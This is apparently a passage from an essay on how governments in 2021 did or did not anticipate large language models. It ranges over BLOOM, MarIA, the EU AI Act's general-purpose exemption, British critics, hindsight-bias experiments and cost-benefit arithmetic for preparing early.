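Wu Dao also shows that building a large model did not guarantee a popular product. When ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese investors and researchers felt that the country had been caught off guard, and some asked why China had not done the long-term research that could have produced it (Tech Monitor). Chinese organisations had already built several models of GPT-3's size or larger, but none that the public wanted to talk to. The academy had recognised that scale mattered, which is different from predicting how people would use large models.

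### France, Spain and Sweden

BigScience grew out of conversations in early 2021 between Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and the people who run France's public supercomputers. They wanted researchers to build a model the size of GPT-3 in the open, because only companies could then afford to build one and outsiders could not examine how these models worked. Hundreds of researchers joined. French research agencies contributed time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris, where the model, BLOOM, was trained for three and a half months in 2022.

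*BLOOM* (2022) gives the model's size as 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, which can hardly be a coincidence. The project also copied GPT-3's main weakness, too little training data for the model's size. BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens, or roughly two per parameter, which is a tenth of the ratio in DeepMind's correction to the scaling laws. Training began in the month the correction came out, so BigScience could not easily have used it. BLOOM differed from GPT-3 in its languages. The researchers chose text in 46, including several African and Indian languages that American companies had largely neglected.

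France's part in this shows that a government can prepare for a technology without forecasting it. The government had bought the Jean Zay supercomputer under the AI programme that followed Villani's 2018 report. Villani did not foresee a model like BLOOM, but a large computer is useful for many kinds of research. When researchers asked for time to train a language model, the agencies that ran the machine could agree without first persuading a minister that such models would become important.

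The Spanish project started with Spanish websites that the National Library of Spain had copied for its archive between 2009 and 2019. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center used nearly 7 million processor-hours to remove duplicates and unusable text, which left 570 gigabytes, or 135 billion words. *MarIA* (2021) describes the four models that the centre trained on this text, two of the same type as BERT and two of the same type as GPT-2. The centre offered the models to companies and researchers.

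Those 570 gigabytes happen to equal the amount of web text that OpenAI had kept for GPT-3. But the larger of the two BERT-type models has only 355 million parameters, about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's number, and can run on a single graphics chip, according to *A Survey of Spanish Clinical Language Models* (2023). The Spanish researchers had clearly accepted that one pre-trained model could serve many tasks, but they were not expecting a huge one to learn new skills.

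Spain's state secretariat for digitalisation and AI funded MarIA under a language technology plan that the country had begun in 2015, two years before the Transformer. The plan was meant to make software work better in Spanish. The project therefore used the latest method to pursue an old policy, which would have made just as much sense if language models had stopped improving in 2021.

Sweden had the same concern about a much smaller language. Its National Library released a Swedish version of BERT in 2020, earlier than any of the projects in the table. AI Sweden, a national centre that the government helps to fund, then worked with the state research institute RISE on GPT-SW3, a Swedish model similar to GPT-3. They trained the first version on about 100 gigabytes of text, using Berzelius, a computer at Linköping University donated by a private foundation. The developers expected that Swedish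 companies and public agencies would all need such a model, but that few could build their own.

National libraries and supercomputing centres had practical reasons to notice large language models early. A library with a digital archive has text that it wants people to use, and a computing centre has staff who read technical papers to learn what their machines will have to run. The ministries that wrote national strategies had less contact with the technical work and, unlike the libraries and computing centres, had to produce a theory of how AI would change the economy.

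### A committee in Washington

The White House and the National Science Foundation set up the American task force on 10 June 2021, as Congress had ordered in that year's defence act. Its 12 members, from government, universities and companies, had to plan a national AI research resource of computers and data that academics could share. The resource was meant to address the widening gap between what companies and universities could afford. Large models caused that gap, although Congress had not singled out language models.

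The committee included people who understood the subject. Andrew Moore of Google had just served on the national security commission, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford co-wrote that August's report on foundation models with many others. But the committee had been asked for a plan, which it delivered in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, with a request for $2.6 billion over six years. A pilot opened a year later. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) describes it as a marketplace where companies offer donated resources alongside the government's own computers.

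So the United States identified the right shortage in 2021 and gave researchers nothing from the new resource for two and a half years. France allotted its computing time within months, at a tiny fraction of the cost, because it had already bought the computer. (American academics could still apply for time on existing government machines, so the contrast is a little unfair.)

### The European Union's draft law

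The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. It modelled the draft on the EU's rules for products such as machinery, medical devices and toys. Products of this kind have a known job, and an inspector can check whether they do it safely. The Commission accordingly sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents:

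- It banned a few purposes outright, such as the scoring of citizens' general behaviour by public authorities.
- It classed others as high-risk. These were safety parts of regulated products and uses in eight listed areas, including hiring, education and policing. Providers would have to control the quality of their training data, keep records, test for accuracy and let people oversee the system.
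- It required companies to tell people when they were talking to a machine, and users to label deepfakes.
- It left nearly everything else alone.

GPT-3 did not fit anywhere on this list. OpenAI did not sell it for any particular use, and customers used it for games, advertising copy and email. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* and the accompanying draft come closest to describing foundation models when they list "pre-trained models" among the components that a company might buy from a supplier. Suppliers "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the company that used the component, according to a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties.

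The Commission called its definition of AI "future-proof" and gave itself the power to add high-risk uses later, though only within the eight areas. Its proposal also covered chatbots, but its deepfake rule applied only to images, audio and video, even though OpenAI had warned about fake articles more than two years earlier. The briefs for the American Congress had also left out text.

Many observers were surprised that the draft did not mention general-purpose AI, according to the New Statesman. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023) says the draft might nonetheless have seemed appropriate for the technology of the time. That is true of most AI systems then in use, but it is hard to accept for GPT-3, which developers had been building into products for most of a year.

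Two groups told the Commission about the gap in August 2021. The first was the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. In its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August, the institute predicted that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3" and asked for an assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses.

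Six days later, researchers at Cambridge and Valencia responded to the draft in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They broadly supported the draft, but pointed out that if a company fine-tuned a general language model for legal or medical decisions, it was unclear whether the duties would fall on that company or on the model's original maker. They thought firms could exploit the confusion, and urged the Commission to deal with general-purpose systems "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market".

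Two of their smaller points anticipated later developments even better. They noticed that a digital assistant might give people financial, legal or medical advice, with serious consequences, and that none of the eight areas seemed to cover this. Many people now use chatbots for such advice. They also suggested that the EU's public database of AI systems might one day need to record a model's parameters and the computing power used to train it. The final law uses training compute as the main test of which models are subject to extra duties, as its lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, explained to Samila (2024) in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

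They were less sure which technology would become general, and named MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, alongside GPT-3. But a legislator did not need to know which, because both raised the same problem of divided responsibility.

### The exemption of November 2021

The draft then went to the Council of the EU, where the member governments negotiate laws. Slovenia held the rotating presidency and therefore drafted the compromises. Eighteen governments sent written comments, and on 29 November the presidency circulated a revised text, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It had a new title for general-purpose AI systems, with a single article, 52a:

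1. Selling or using a general-purpose system does not in itself bring that system under the law.
2. Anyone who sells it under their own name, or uses it, for a purpose that the law regulates becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.
3. The same applies to anyone who builds it into a regulated system, whether or not they modify it.
4. It makes no difference whether the general-purpose system is open source.

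If a small firm in Lyon had adapted GPT-3 to rank job applicants, it would have had to show that the training data met the law's standards, because hiring is a high-risk area. But the firm would never have seen those data, and OpenAI, which had, would have owed it only the cooperation mentioned in a recital. If OpenAI had offered the public a general chatbot with no stated purpose, it would probably have had to do little more than tell people that they were talking to a machine.

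The presidency's reason for this arrangement was that the maker of a general-purpose system may have little or no influence over whether a later product complies, as the Council of the EU had explained in a progress report a week earlier. OpenAI could not know what every customer was doing, and it seems harsh to make it answer for a use it never chose. But the firm in Lyon has just as little influence over how OpenAI trained the model, so the article solved the problem for OpenAI by making it worse for the firm. Several governments seem to have recognized this, since they asked for another look at how the law divided responsibility along the chain from developer to user.

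Later critics blamed the framework itself. Boine and Rolnick (2023) subtitled their analysis, *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, "trying to fit a square peg into ...".

The presidency defined "general purpose AI systems" by functions such as recognising images or speech, generating audio or video, detecting patterns, answering questions and translating. The category therefore included models like GPT-3 but also ordinary components, such as a speech recogniser that does one thing but can be used in a car, a phone or a call centre. An official could have supported Article 52a while thinking mainly of the components. Elsewhere in the same document, however, the presidency added "generative AI systems (such as text, video or images)" to the explanation of what AI is, so somebody in the negotiations knew that machines were writing text. The rule on labelling deepfakes still did not cover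 text.

### Was the exemption a failure of foresight?

Science|Business, a news service on research policy, covered the dispute soon after the text came out. Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute thought a company could avoid the law by not declaring a purpose. He also thought the burden would pass from the American and Chinese companies that owned the big models to the small European firms that adapted them. His colleague Mark Brakel feared that legislators would have to keep amending the law as new uses appeared. Both wanted the law to treat foundation models as high-risk from the start. Sébastien Krier, a policy researcher at Stanford, thought that went too far because some uses, such as making art, are harmless. He still favoured regular checks for bias and unexpected behaviour.

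A Commission spokesman replied that the law was meant to examine how a technology was used, not the technology itself. He said regulators would look closely at the technology behind any high-risk use, and that the list of high-risk uses could grow.

Even Percy Liang, who had led the Stanford report on foundation models, agreed with the Commission that it made sense to begin with particular applications, because researchers did not yet know how to evaluate a foundation model and it was "really difficult" to regulate one in a meaningful way. An application such as a self-driving car is much easier to evaluate. He also warned that infrastructure is hard to change once people have built on it, which is an argument for acting early.

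Liang's point is a strong argument against detailed safety standards in 2021 but a weaker defence of Article 52a. A law could have required OpenAI to tell its customers what was in the training data and which failures it had found, without anyone deciding how to grade the model as a whole. Customers would have needed this information to meet their own duties.

The Council changed course six months later, in May 2022, when the French presidency proposed to delete Article 52a and to place some of the duties on general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The Council had therefore begun to bring general-purpose systems into the law half a year before ChatGPT was released. Mazzini later recalled that the original proposal had no rules on foundation models and that the Parliament and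 the Council added them after ChatGPT emerged. That timing is right for the rules in the final law.

The EU's negotiators therefore cannot claim they were unaware of the problem. Outside experts had described it to the Commission in writing, using GPT-3 as the example, and the Council had named the category. The negotiators misjudged who should be responsible, and perhaps how soon it would matter. That is more serious than ignorance but also more common, since people who negotiate laws often choose the less demanding rule when experts disagree.

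On 28 January 2022, China's internet regulator published draft rules on "deep synthesis", its term for content made or altered by AI. The draft covered text and dialogue as well as faces and voices, and it required labels. Tech Monitor called the final rules "remarkably prescient". The regulator must have done most of the work in 2021, so a government could already write a rule covering machine-written text that year. But the regulator wanted to control what people read online, and it would have wanted such a rule for that reason whether or not it expected ChatGPT.

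### Foresight, imitation or small bets

Most of these bodies acted more from imitation than from foresight. The academy in Beijing was racing OpenAI, BigScience almost matched GPT-3's parameter count, and AI Sweden even borrowed the GPT name. This is enough to answer the claim that governments could not have known, because these bodies had to know about OpenAI's work to copy it. It does not show that anyone expected the models to become as capable or as popular as they did.

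The sums were small. BLOOM's computing time cost about a thousandth of the €3 billion that Germany had set aside for its AI strategy. An official could sensibly have approved that spending while giving language models only one chance in twenty of becoming important, or simply to keep good researchers in the country. The funding is therefore weaker evidence that the French agencies foresaw the models' importance. The small sums also make it harder to excuse governments that did nothing, since they could have afforded the same bet even if they had the same doubts.

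Counting only the projects that succeeded could also mislead, because public bodies backed many other ideas about AI and the mind in those years. The Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with the aim of simulating a human brain on a computer, cost about €600 million over ten years, most of it from the EU, and fell far short of that aim. If it had succeeded and language models had stalled, historians might now be asking why so few governments had studied the brain, and MarIA would be remembered mainly as a minor project involving library archives.

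Even allowing for hindsight, knowledge of large language models was close at hand for governments in 2021. The French state owned the computer on which BLOOM was trained, and the Spanish secretariat responsible for AI was paying for MarIA. In several countries, an official drafting a strategy that year could have learned enough by calling the national library, without relying on a pseudonymous blogger or a company's sales pitch.

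## 2022 to 2026: the charge of failure and the defence of hindsight bias

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It gained its first million users in about five days, according to Fortune (2023). By the end of January it probably had 100 million a month, according to a UBS estimate based on data from an analytics firm (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*). TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). Within months, critics were asking why governments had not been ready, and some of the people they accused replied that nobody had seen it coming.

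### What surprised OpenAI

OpenAI itself had not expected success on this scale. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on the chatbot. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the company saw it as a "research preview", a more polished version of a two-year-old technology that would also bring in public feedback. John Schulman, a co-founder, expected it to gain a following but not to go mainstream. Liam Fedus, a scientist, thought it was unlikely to succeed because so many companies had already tried to build a general-purpose chatbot, though a private trial had encouraged him. Three months after the release, Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said he still did not know why it had spread so fast.

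The people who released the product knew far more about it than any official could have, and even at its release they misjudged how it would be received. It would be unreasonable to blame a ministry for failing to predict that reception in 2021.

However, OpenAI's staff were not surprised by what ChatGPT could do. It ran on GPT-3.5, an updated GPT-3, and Leike pointed out that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Schulman said that ChatGPT scored about the same as those models on standard tests. OpenAI had mainly made the model easier to use, by adding conversations to the training data and training it to give the kind of answers people preferred when they compared them. It had used much the same method for InstructGPT, which it released in January 2022 but never promoted to the public. Defenders of governments can therefore cite OpenAI's surprise at the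 size of the audience, but that surprise does not prove that the model's abilities were unforeseeable.

Agarwal said that problems OpenAI already knew about, such as bias, had become critical once so many people were using ChatGPT. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had described several of these problems in March 2021. A government that had started working on them in 2021 would have been better prepared for ChatGPT, even if it had not foreseen it.

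### The critics' case

The most detailed accusations came from Britain, where critics could fault a national AI institute, an AI Council and an AI strategy.

The first major British report, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), came out in February 2023 and was fairly mild. Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, asked the government to develop its own general-purpose AI systems and warned that it might have only a few months to catch up. But they thought the government's existing plans, including the 2021 strategy, showed a coherent vision, better than that of most comparable countries, and mainly needed money.

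In June Blair and Hague published a second, much harsher report under the same title. They wrote that "existing government channels have failed to anticipate the trajectory of progress". They said that official advisers had not noticed the Transformer or large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines, and that the latest strategies of the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute barely mentioned such models.

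Blair and Hague's explanation was that neural networks had been out of favour until about 2013, particularly in Britain, so many of the country's senior AI academics had made their names with other methods. They compared these academics to the biochemists of the 1940s, whose approach to understanding life soon gave way to molecular biology. By 2023 most of the best knowledge was in companies, and some people there had privately warned of major risks.

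Blair and Hague's opinion of the British strategy changed between February and June 2023, although the strategy itself did not. Their second report was specifically about AI, which partly explains the change. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 in March, but a model released in 2023 is not evidence about the quality of a document written in 2021. Their complaint was also slightly unfair because the strategy discussed artificial general intelligence, though not large language models.

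The Alan Turing Institute drew the harshest criticism. Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, called it "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK". His remark appears in *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay on Alec Muffett's blog based on interviews with current and former staff, academics and civil servants. The government announced the institute in 2014, when "big data" was fashionable, and added AI to its duties in 2017. According to the essay, the institute published nothing that mentioned language models until early 2023. Its big annual conference that year had one talk on generative AI, by Gary Marcus.

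The institute's senior researchers said in their defence that language models had surprised the whole world. "Hindsight is a wonderful thing," said Michael Wooldridge, its director of foundational AI research. But according to the essay, the models were never secret. The investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth had covered them in their widely read *State of AI Report* in 2019, and British national newspapers had reported OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2.

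The essay is right that the information was public, but it relies heavily on unnamed insiders and overstates its case in places. The institute was already consulting companies and public bodies through a programme on foundation models by December 2022, according to the AI Council, so at least some of its staff were working on the subject. Wooldridge took up his post only in 2022, so it was not his job to watch GPT-3 for the institute in 2020.

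The institute's behaviour after ChatGPT's release is harder to defend. Its 2023 relaunch strategy mentions large language models once in 66 pages. The defence of hindsight bias does not apply here, because the models were in the news every day by then.

Later official criticism was mostly about matters other than foresight. In April 2026, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026), the government's research funding body found that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", though it also saw clear evidence of scientific excellence. An organisation can lack focus without having missed any developments, so the review only indirectly supports the charge of poor foresight.

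In *Time moves fast in AI years, and Britain is nowhere near ready*, Tom Westgarth extended the charge to governments in general. He compared the years after GPT-3 to the first weeks of 2020, when hospitals in Lombardy were filling up and other countries did little. He thought rapid growth should have prompted governments to act in both cases.

But the comparison is weak in one respect, because scaling laws did not predict social effects. In February 2020 an official could estimate the coming demand for hospital beds by multiplying the number of covid cases by the share of patients who needed one. Extending a scaling law only predicted a lower loss, which an official could not convert into numbers of users, lost jobs or cheating students. Westgarth made a stronger point about what the government had in place in 2023. The Office for AI had only a couple of dozen staff, the AI strategy had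 no funding of its own, and some departments were monitoring new AI developments without coordinating with one another.

### When formal advice arrived

In December 2022 the AI Council advised ministers to build a national capability in large language models. It warned that Britain was behind and could come to depend on foreign companies for an important technology. It suggested that the models could tutor schoolchildren, summarise patients' records for doctors and help people find public services. The threats it listed that might appear within two to five years included models that scan software for weaknesses and write code to exploit them. The recommendation itself was only that the government should examine the options with industry and universities, work out the risks of doing nothing, and make a plan.

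The Council's draft memo uses GPT-3 as its example of recent progress and never mentions ChatGPT. It describes five years of rapid development, which would put the start in about 2017. The Council published its roadmap about three years later, in January 2021, and did not mention language models. It could have made most of the memo's argument then, since GPT-3 was public and it was already clear that only large companies could afford to build such a model.

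The memo came 31 months after the GPT-3 paper, but the government announced a taskforce on foundation models only about three months after the memo, in March 2023, and gave it an initial £100 million in April. These dates suggest that the advisers caused more of the delay than the ministers did. But ChatGPT had become famous in the meantime, and it may have persuaded ministers more than the memo did. The Council's critics therefore cannot be sure that the same memo would have changed anything in 2021.

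The AI Council stood by its earlier work. In its April 2023 briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity*, it called its roadmap and the 2021 strategy a basis for policy on the new models. Wendy Hall, a member of the Council, told a UK parliamentary committee that the strategy had been good and was still relevant. This is partly true, since a country needs skilled people, computers and competent regulators for almost any kind of AI. But a plan that would read the same whether or not language models existed gave officials no guidance on what to do first when those models arrived.

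### Experiments on hindsight

Psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome distorts judgement. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the first well-known experiment. Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a little-known event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gave facts favouring each side. For example, the Gurkhas were brave and knew the mountains, but numbered only about 12,000.

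One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an extra sentence saying how the war had ended. Fischhoff gave each of these four a different ending, so three of them were told a false one. He then asked everyone to judge from the passage how likely each ending had been.

| Ending | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate by students who read that this was the ending |
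|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The students thought the ending they read had been more likely than the first group did, whichever ending it was. This happened in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons across four events, and the average rise was 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

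The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won rated the importance of British officers having learned caution after sharp defeats at 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Hindsight has probably made the scaling-law papers seem more important in the same way. In 2020 they looked like a few technical results among many, but they now look like the obvious place to start a history of the subject.

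Fischhoff also expressed the effect in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. On average, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds that people gave it, and the multiplier ranged from 1.2 to 3.5. These figures allow a rough correction for hindsight. Suppose someone today thinks that an informed official in 2021 should have given language models an even chance, or odds of 1 to 1, of becoming important within a few years. Halving those odds lowers the probability from 50% to about 33%, and dividing them by 3.5 lowers it to about 22%, which is much less confident but still well above zero.

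The distortion may be larger in practice, because people have lived with ChatGPT for years, while Fischhoff's students had read one sentence. However, the evidence for his original result is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a register of repeated studies, lists one successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two later failures that also examined the role of depressive symptoms.

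Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, ran an experiment closer to the question of blame. One group decided in advance whether a city should pay staff to tend a bridge over the winter in case of a flood. Two other groups acted as jurors after a flood and decided whether the city should have hired the staff. All three groups received the same expert testimony. Only 24% of the first group thought the precaution necessary, compared with 56.9% of the jurors, according to Temple University's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023).

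One group of jurors had also heard a judge warn that it is hard to estimate an event's likelihood after learning that it happened, but the warning made no difference. So a critic of the 2021 strategies who begins by acknowledging hindsight bias has probably not escaped it. It is safer to use judgements that people wrote down at the time, such as the probabilities in Steinhardt's forecasting contest, which were far too low.

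Learning from an outcome isn't always a mistake, though. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for not systematically considering what an outcome reveals about its earlier probability or the quality of a decision. Suppose that in 2021 one adviser gave capable chatbots a 50% chance of arriving within four years and another gave them 5%. If they arrive in that time, it is rational to trust the first adviser more, because that adviser gave the outcome ten times the probability. But it would be hindsight bias to assume that a minister in 2021 already knew which adviser to trust.

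Hindsight can also distort the defence. Some of Fischhoff's later subjects overestimated what other people had known, but people who missed something are tempted to remember that everyone else missed it too. The academy in Beijing started work on a rival to GPT-3 within five months of the GPT-3 paper, so the claim that language models surprised the whole world is too strong.

### Signals and noise

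Fischhoff took much of his inspiration from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. In the winter of 1941, American intelligence had many signs of a coming Japanese attack, and investigators blamed the naval commander in Hawaii, Admiral Kimmel, for missing them. Fischhoff later praised Wohlstetter for showing that these signals had been buried in noise, her word for all the other signs, which pointed to different targets or to nothing. She wrote that before an event, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

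Governments in 2020 and 2021 heard claims about many technologies. According to *How not to build an AI Institute*, the British government alone chose seven different sets of priority technologies between 2012 and 2023. Driverless cars, digital twins and blockchain (a record that many organisations keep jointly) all had enthusiastic supporters, and language models received less official attention than any of them.

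| Technology | What governments were hoping for | What existed by the end of 2021 | What wide use required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | In 2017 the British chancellor wanted them on the roads by 2021 | Taxis without drivers in part of the Phoenix area | Near-perfect reliability and new traffic laws |
| Digital twins | A British national programme, begun in 2018, to link models of roads, pipes and power lines | Useful models of single engines, buildings and factories | Many owners sharing data in compatible formats |
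| Blockchain | Germany adopted a national strategy for it in 2019 | Cryptocurrencies, and many trials in trade and public records | Many organisations changing their systems together |
| Large language models | Very little | Copilot, programs built on GPT-3, and better search results | A person with a web browser |

Measured improvement was not enough for a drafter to pick out language models. Their scaling laws were unusual because they related progress to something a company could buy, but driverless cars had a record of measured improvement too. Companies testing them in California had to report how often a human driver took over, and the leading company's figures had improved for years. That trend was real, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but people who extended it in 2017 got the date wrong by years.

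The required level of reliability was a better clue. A car that handles 99% of junctions correctly is still dangerous, so its maker earns almost nothing from the progress up to that point, but a program that writes a usable first draft half the time can save someone an hour. The Stanford panel of September 2021 had seen that incomplete mastery could still be useful, so companies could start selling the models long before they were reliable.

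The amount of coordination each technology needed before people could use it, shown in the last column of the table, was another clue. A blockchain for shipping documents is of little use until ports, customs offices and shipping lines have all joined, and a city has to allow driverless cars before anyone can ride in one. Language models needed no such coordination. OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, and from then on an official in any supported country could have signed up and spent an afternoon testing it on real letters from the public.

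A drafter who applied these two tests in 2021 would therefore have had fair reasons to rank language models above blockchain. The tests are easier to think of now than they were then, and they would also have let through some technologies that did not change much. They would still have been worth using, because a false alarm would have wasted only a few afternoons.

### What it was worth paying for

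Officials could justify inexpensive preparation without knowing which approach to AI would succeed. Preparing for an approach was worthwhile if *p* × *B* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that it would succeed, *B* is the benefit of having prepared if it did, and *C* is the cost of preparing. The lower the cost relative to the benefit, the less confident a government needed to be. The figures below are invented but realistic.

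A government unit of ten people, set up at the end of 2021 to test new language models and report to ministers, would have cost £4 million over two years. This assumes £150,000 a person per year, including overheads, and £500,000 a year for computing and access to models. In the spring of 2023 the British government committed £100 million to its taskforce and £900 million to a supercomputer, according to Blair and Hague. If the unit's two years of records and experience had helped the government spend that £1 billion 5% better, the benefit would have been £50 million. An 8% chance of that benefit (4 ÷ 50) would have been enough for the expected benefit to match the unit's cost.

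That assumes ministers would have listened. The American commission of March 2021 knew about GPT-3 and still forecast a decade of other methods, so a government doesn't always act on what it knows. If *q* is the chance that ministers follow good advice, the condition becomes *p* × *q* × *B* > *C*. With *q* at one half, the break-even probability doubles to 16%.

A reserve of computing power was a bigger gamble, unless other people could use it. Suppose a government bought a £50 million computer, and having it ready early would be worth an extra £100 million if language models took off. If the machine had no other use, language models would need a 50% chance of taking off for the purchase to break even. But if climate scientists and biologists would get £40 million of value from it anyway, only £10 million would be at risk, and the break-even probability would fall to 10%. The French government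 was in roughly this position with its Jean Zay supercomputer.

| Preparation | Money at risk | Benefit if language models become important | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring unit, ministers always follow its advice | £4 million | £50 million | 8% |
| Monitoring unit, ministers follow its advice half the time | £4 million | £25 million on average | 16% |
| Computer with no other use | £50 million | £100 million | 50% |
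| Computer that other scientists also need | £10 million | £100 million | 10% |

Correcting for hindsight lowered an estimate of 50% to between 22% and 33%. That is high enough to justify the shared computer and either version of the unit, but not a machine with only one use. A more sceptical official who put the chance at 10% could still have justified the unit if ministers were likely to listen.

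Governments can be defended against the more ambitious criticism with the same arithmetic. If the £900 million supercomputer had been worth 80% of its price to other scientists, £180 million would have been at risk. At a probability of 10%, the benefit from language models would have had to reach £1.8 billion to justify that risk, and nobody could have shown in 2021 that it would. The same defence applies to Blair and Hague's call for a national general-purpose AI system, which was a serious proposal in February 2023 but which a finance ministry would have been right to refuse two years earlier.

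A good objection to the example is that language models were not the only candidate. A government that set up a ten-person unit for each of ten technologies would spend £40 million. If each technology had a one-in-ten chance of becoming important, and ministers followed the advice half the time, the average benefit would be only £25 million. A better plan would be to start with one analyst for each technology, at a total cost of £3 million over two years, and build a larger team only where the analyst found rapid, measurable progress or a product that people were already paying for. On the evidence available in 2021, the analyst for language models would have had a strong case for more staff.

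All of this depends on the £50 million estimate. If early knowledge would have improved spending by 1% instead of 5%, the unit's break-even probability would be 40%. But the estimate counts only public spending. It leaves out the burden on schools that had to rethink homework mid-term and on legislators in Brussels who had to rewrite a law.

### What governments have built since 2023

The British government went from almost no monitoring to a specialised body within a year. It chose Ian Hogarth, co-author of the *State of AI Report*, to chair its taskforce. His 2018 essay, which the AI Now Institute calls prescient, predicted that countries would compete over AI. By September 2023 he was answering questions from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee as chair of the taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November the government established the AI Safety Institute,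 since renamed the AI Security Institute, to get closer to the work of the leading companies.

The United States set up a similar institute inside NIST, its standards agency, and the European Union created an AI Office to supervise the largest models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. This went further than Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal, which covered only what an ordinary customer could buy.

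Early access lets a government learn what the newest models can do, which no ministry knew in 2021. But Britain's computing plans suggest that governments still find it difficult to predict what models will be like two or three years later. In June 2023 Blair and Hague calculated that by 2026 the British state would have about as much computing power as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022, and would have to share it among many kinds of research. A new government shelved the planned supercomputer in Edinburgh in 2024 and revived it a year later.

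The latest plans are larger. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* guarantees the AI Security Institute its own share of public computing power. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, the technology secretary promised up to £750 million for the Edinburgh machine and £1 billion to expand the computing available to AI researchers 20-fold. But the demand for computing power had been common knowledge for years by then, so these plans are better evidence that the government has learned from the past few years than that it can see ahead.

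Some critics doubt that watching the frontier was the right lesson. The AI Now Institute argues that Britain's wish to compete in an "AI arms race" has misdirected its policy, because the government judges success by advanced research instead of asking what AI should do for the economy. Without Google DeepMind, it notes, Britain's share of citations among the top 100 recent AI papers would fall from 7.2% to 1.9%. This argument is about how a government should use what it knows. Even a ministry focused on hospitals and small firms would have been better off in 2021 knowing what GPT-3 could do.

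Maintaining such a body may be harder than creating it. Between 2010 and 2023, according to figures the AI Now Institute cites, British governments produced 11 growth plans or industrial strategies under nine business secretaries and seven chancellors. The 2021 strategy had also promised better monitoring of AI, but little came of it before ChatGPT. A monitoring team has to follow the same measurements for years to be most useful, and ministers are most likely to cut it when little seems to be happening.

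The institutes could also publish dated forecasts with probabilities, which no government did in 2021. Ministers could then use this record to judge their advisers. Officials would benefit too, because a future critic could compare their decisions with what those officials had believed when they made them.
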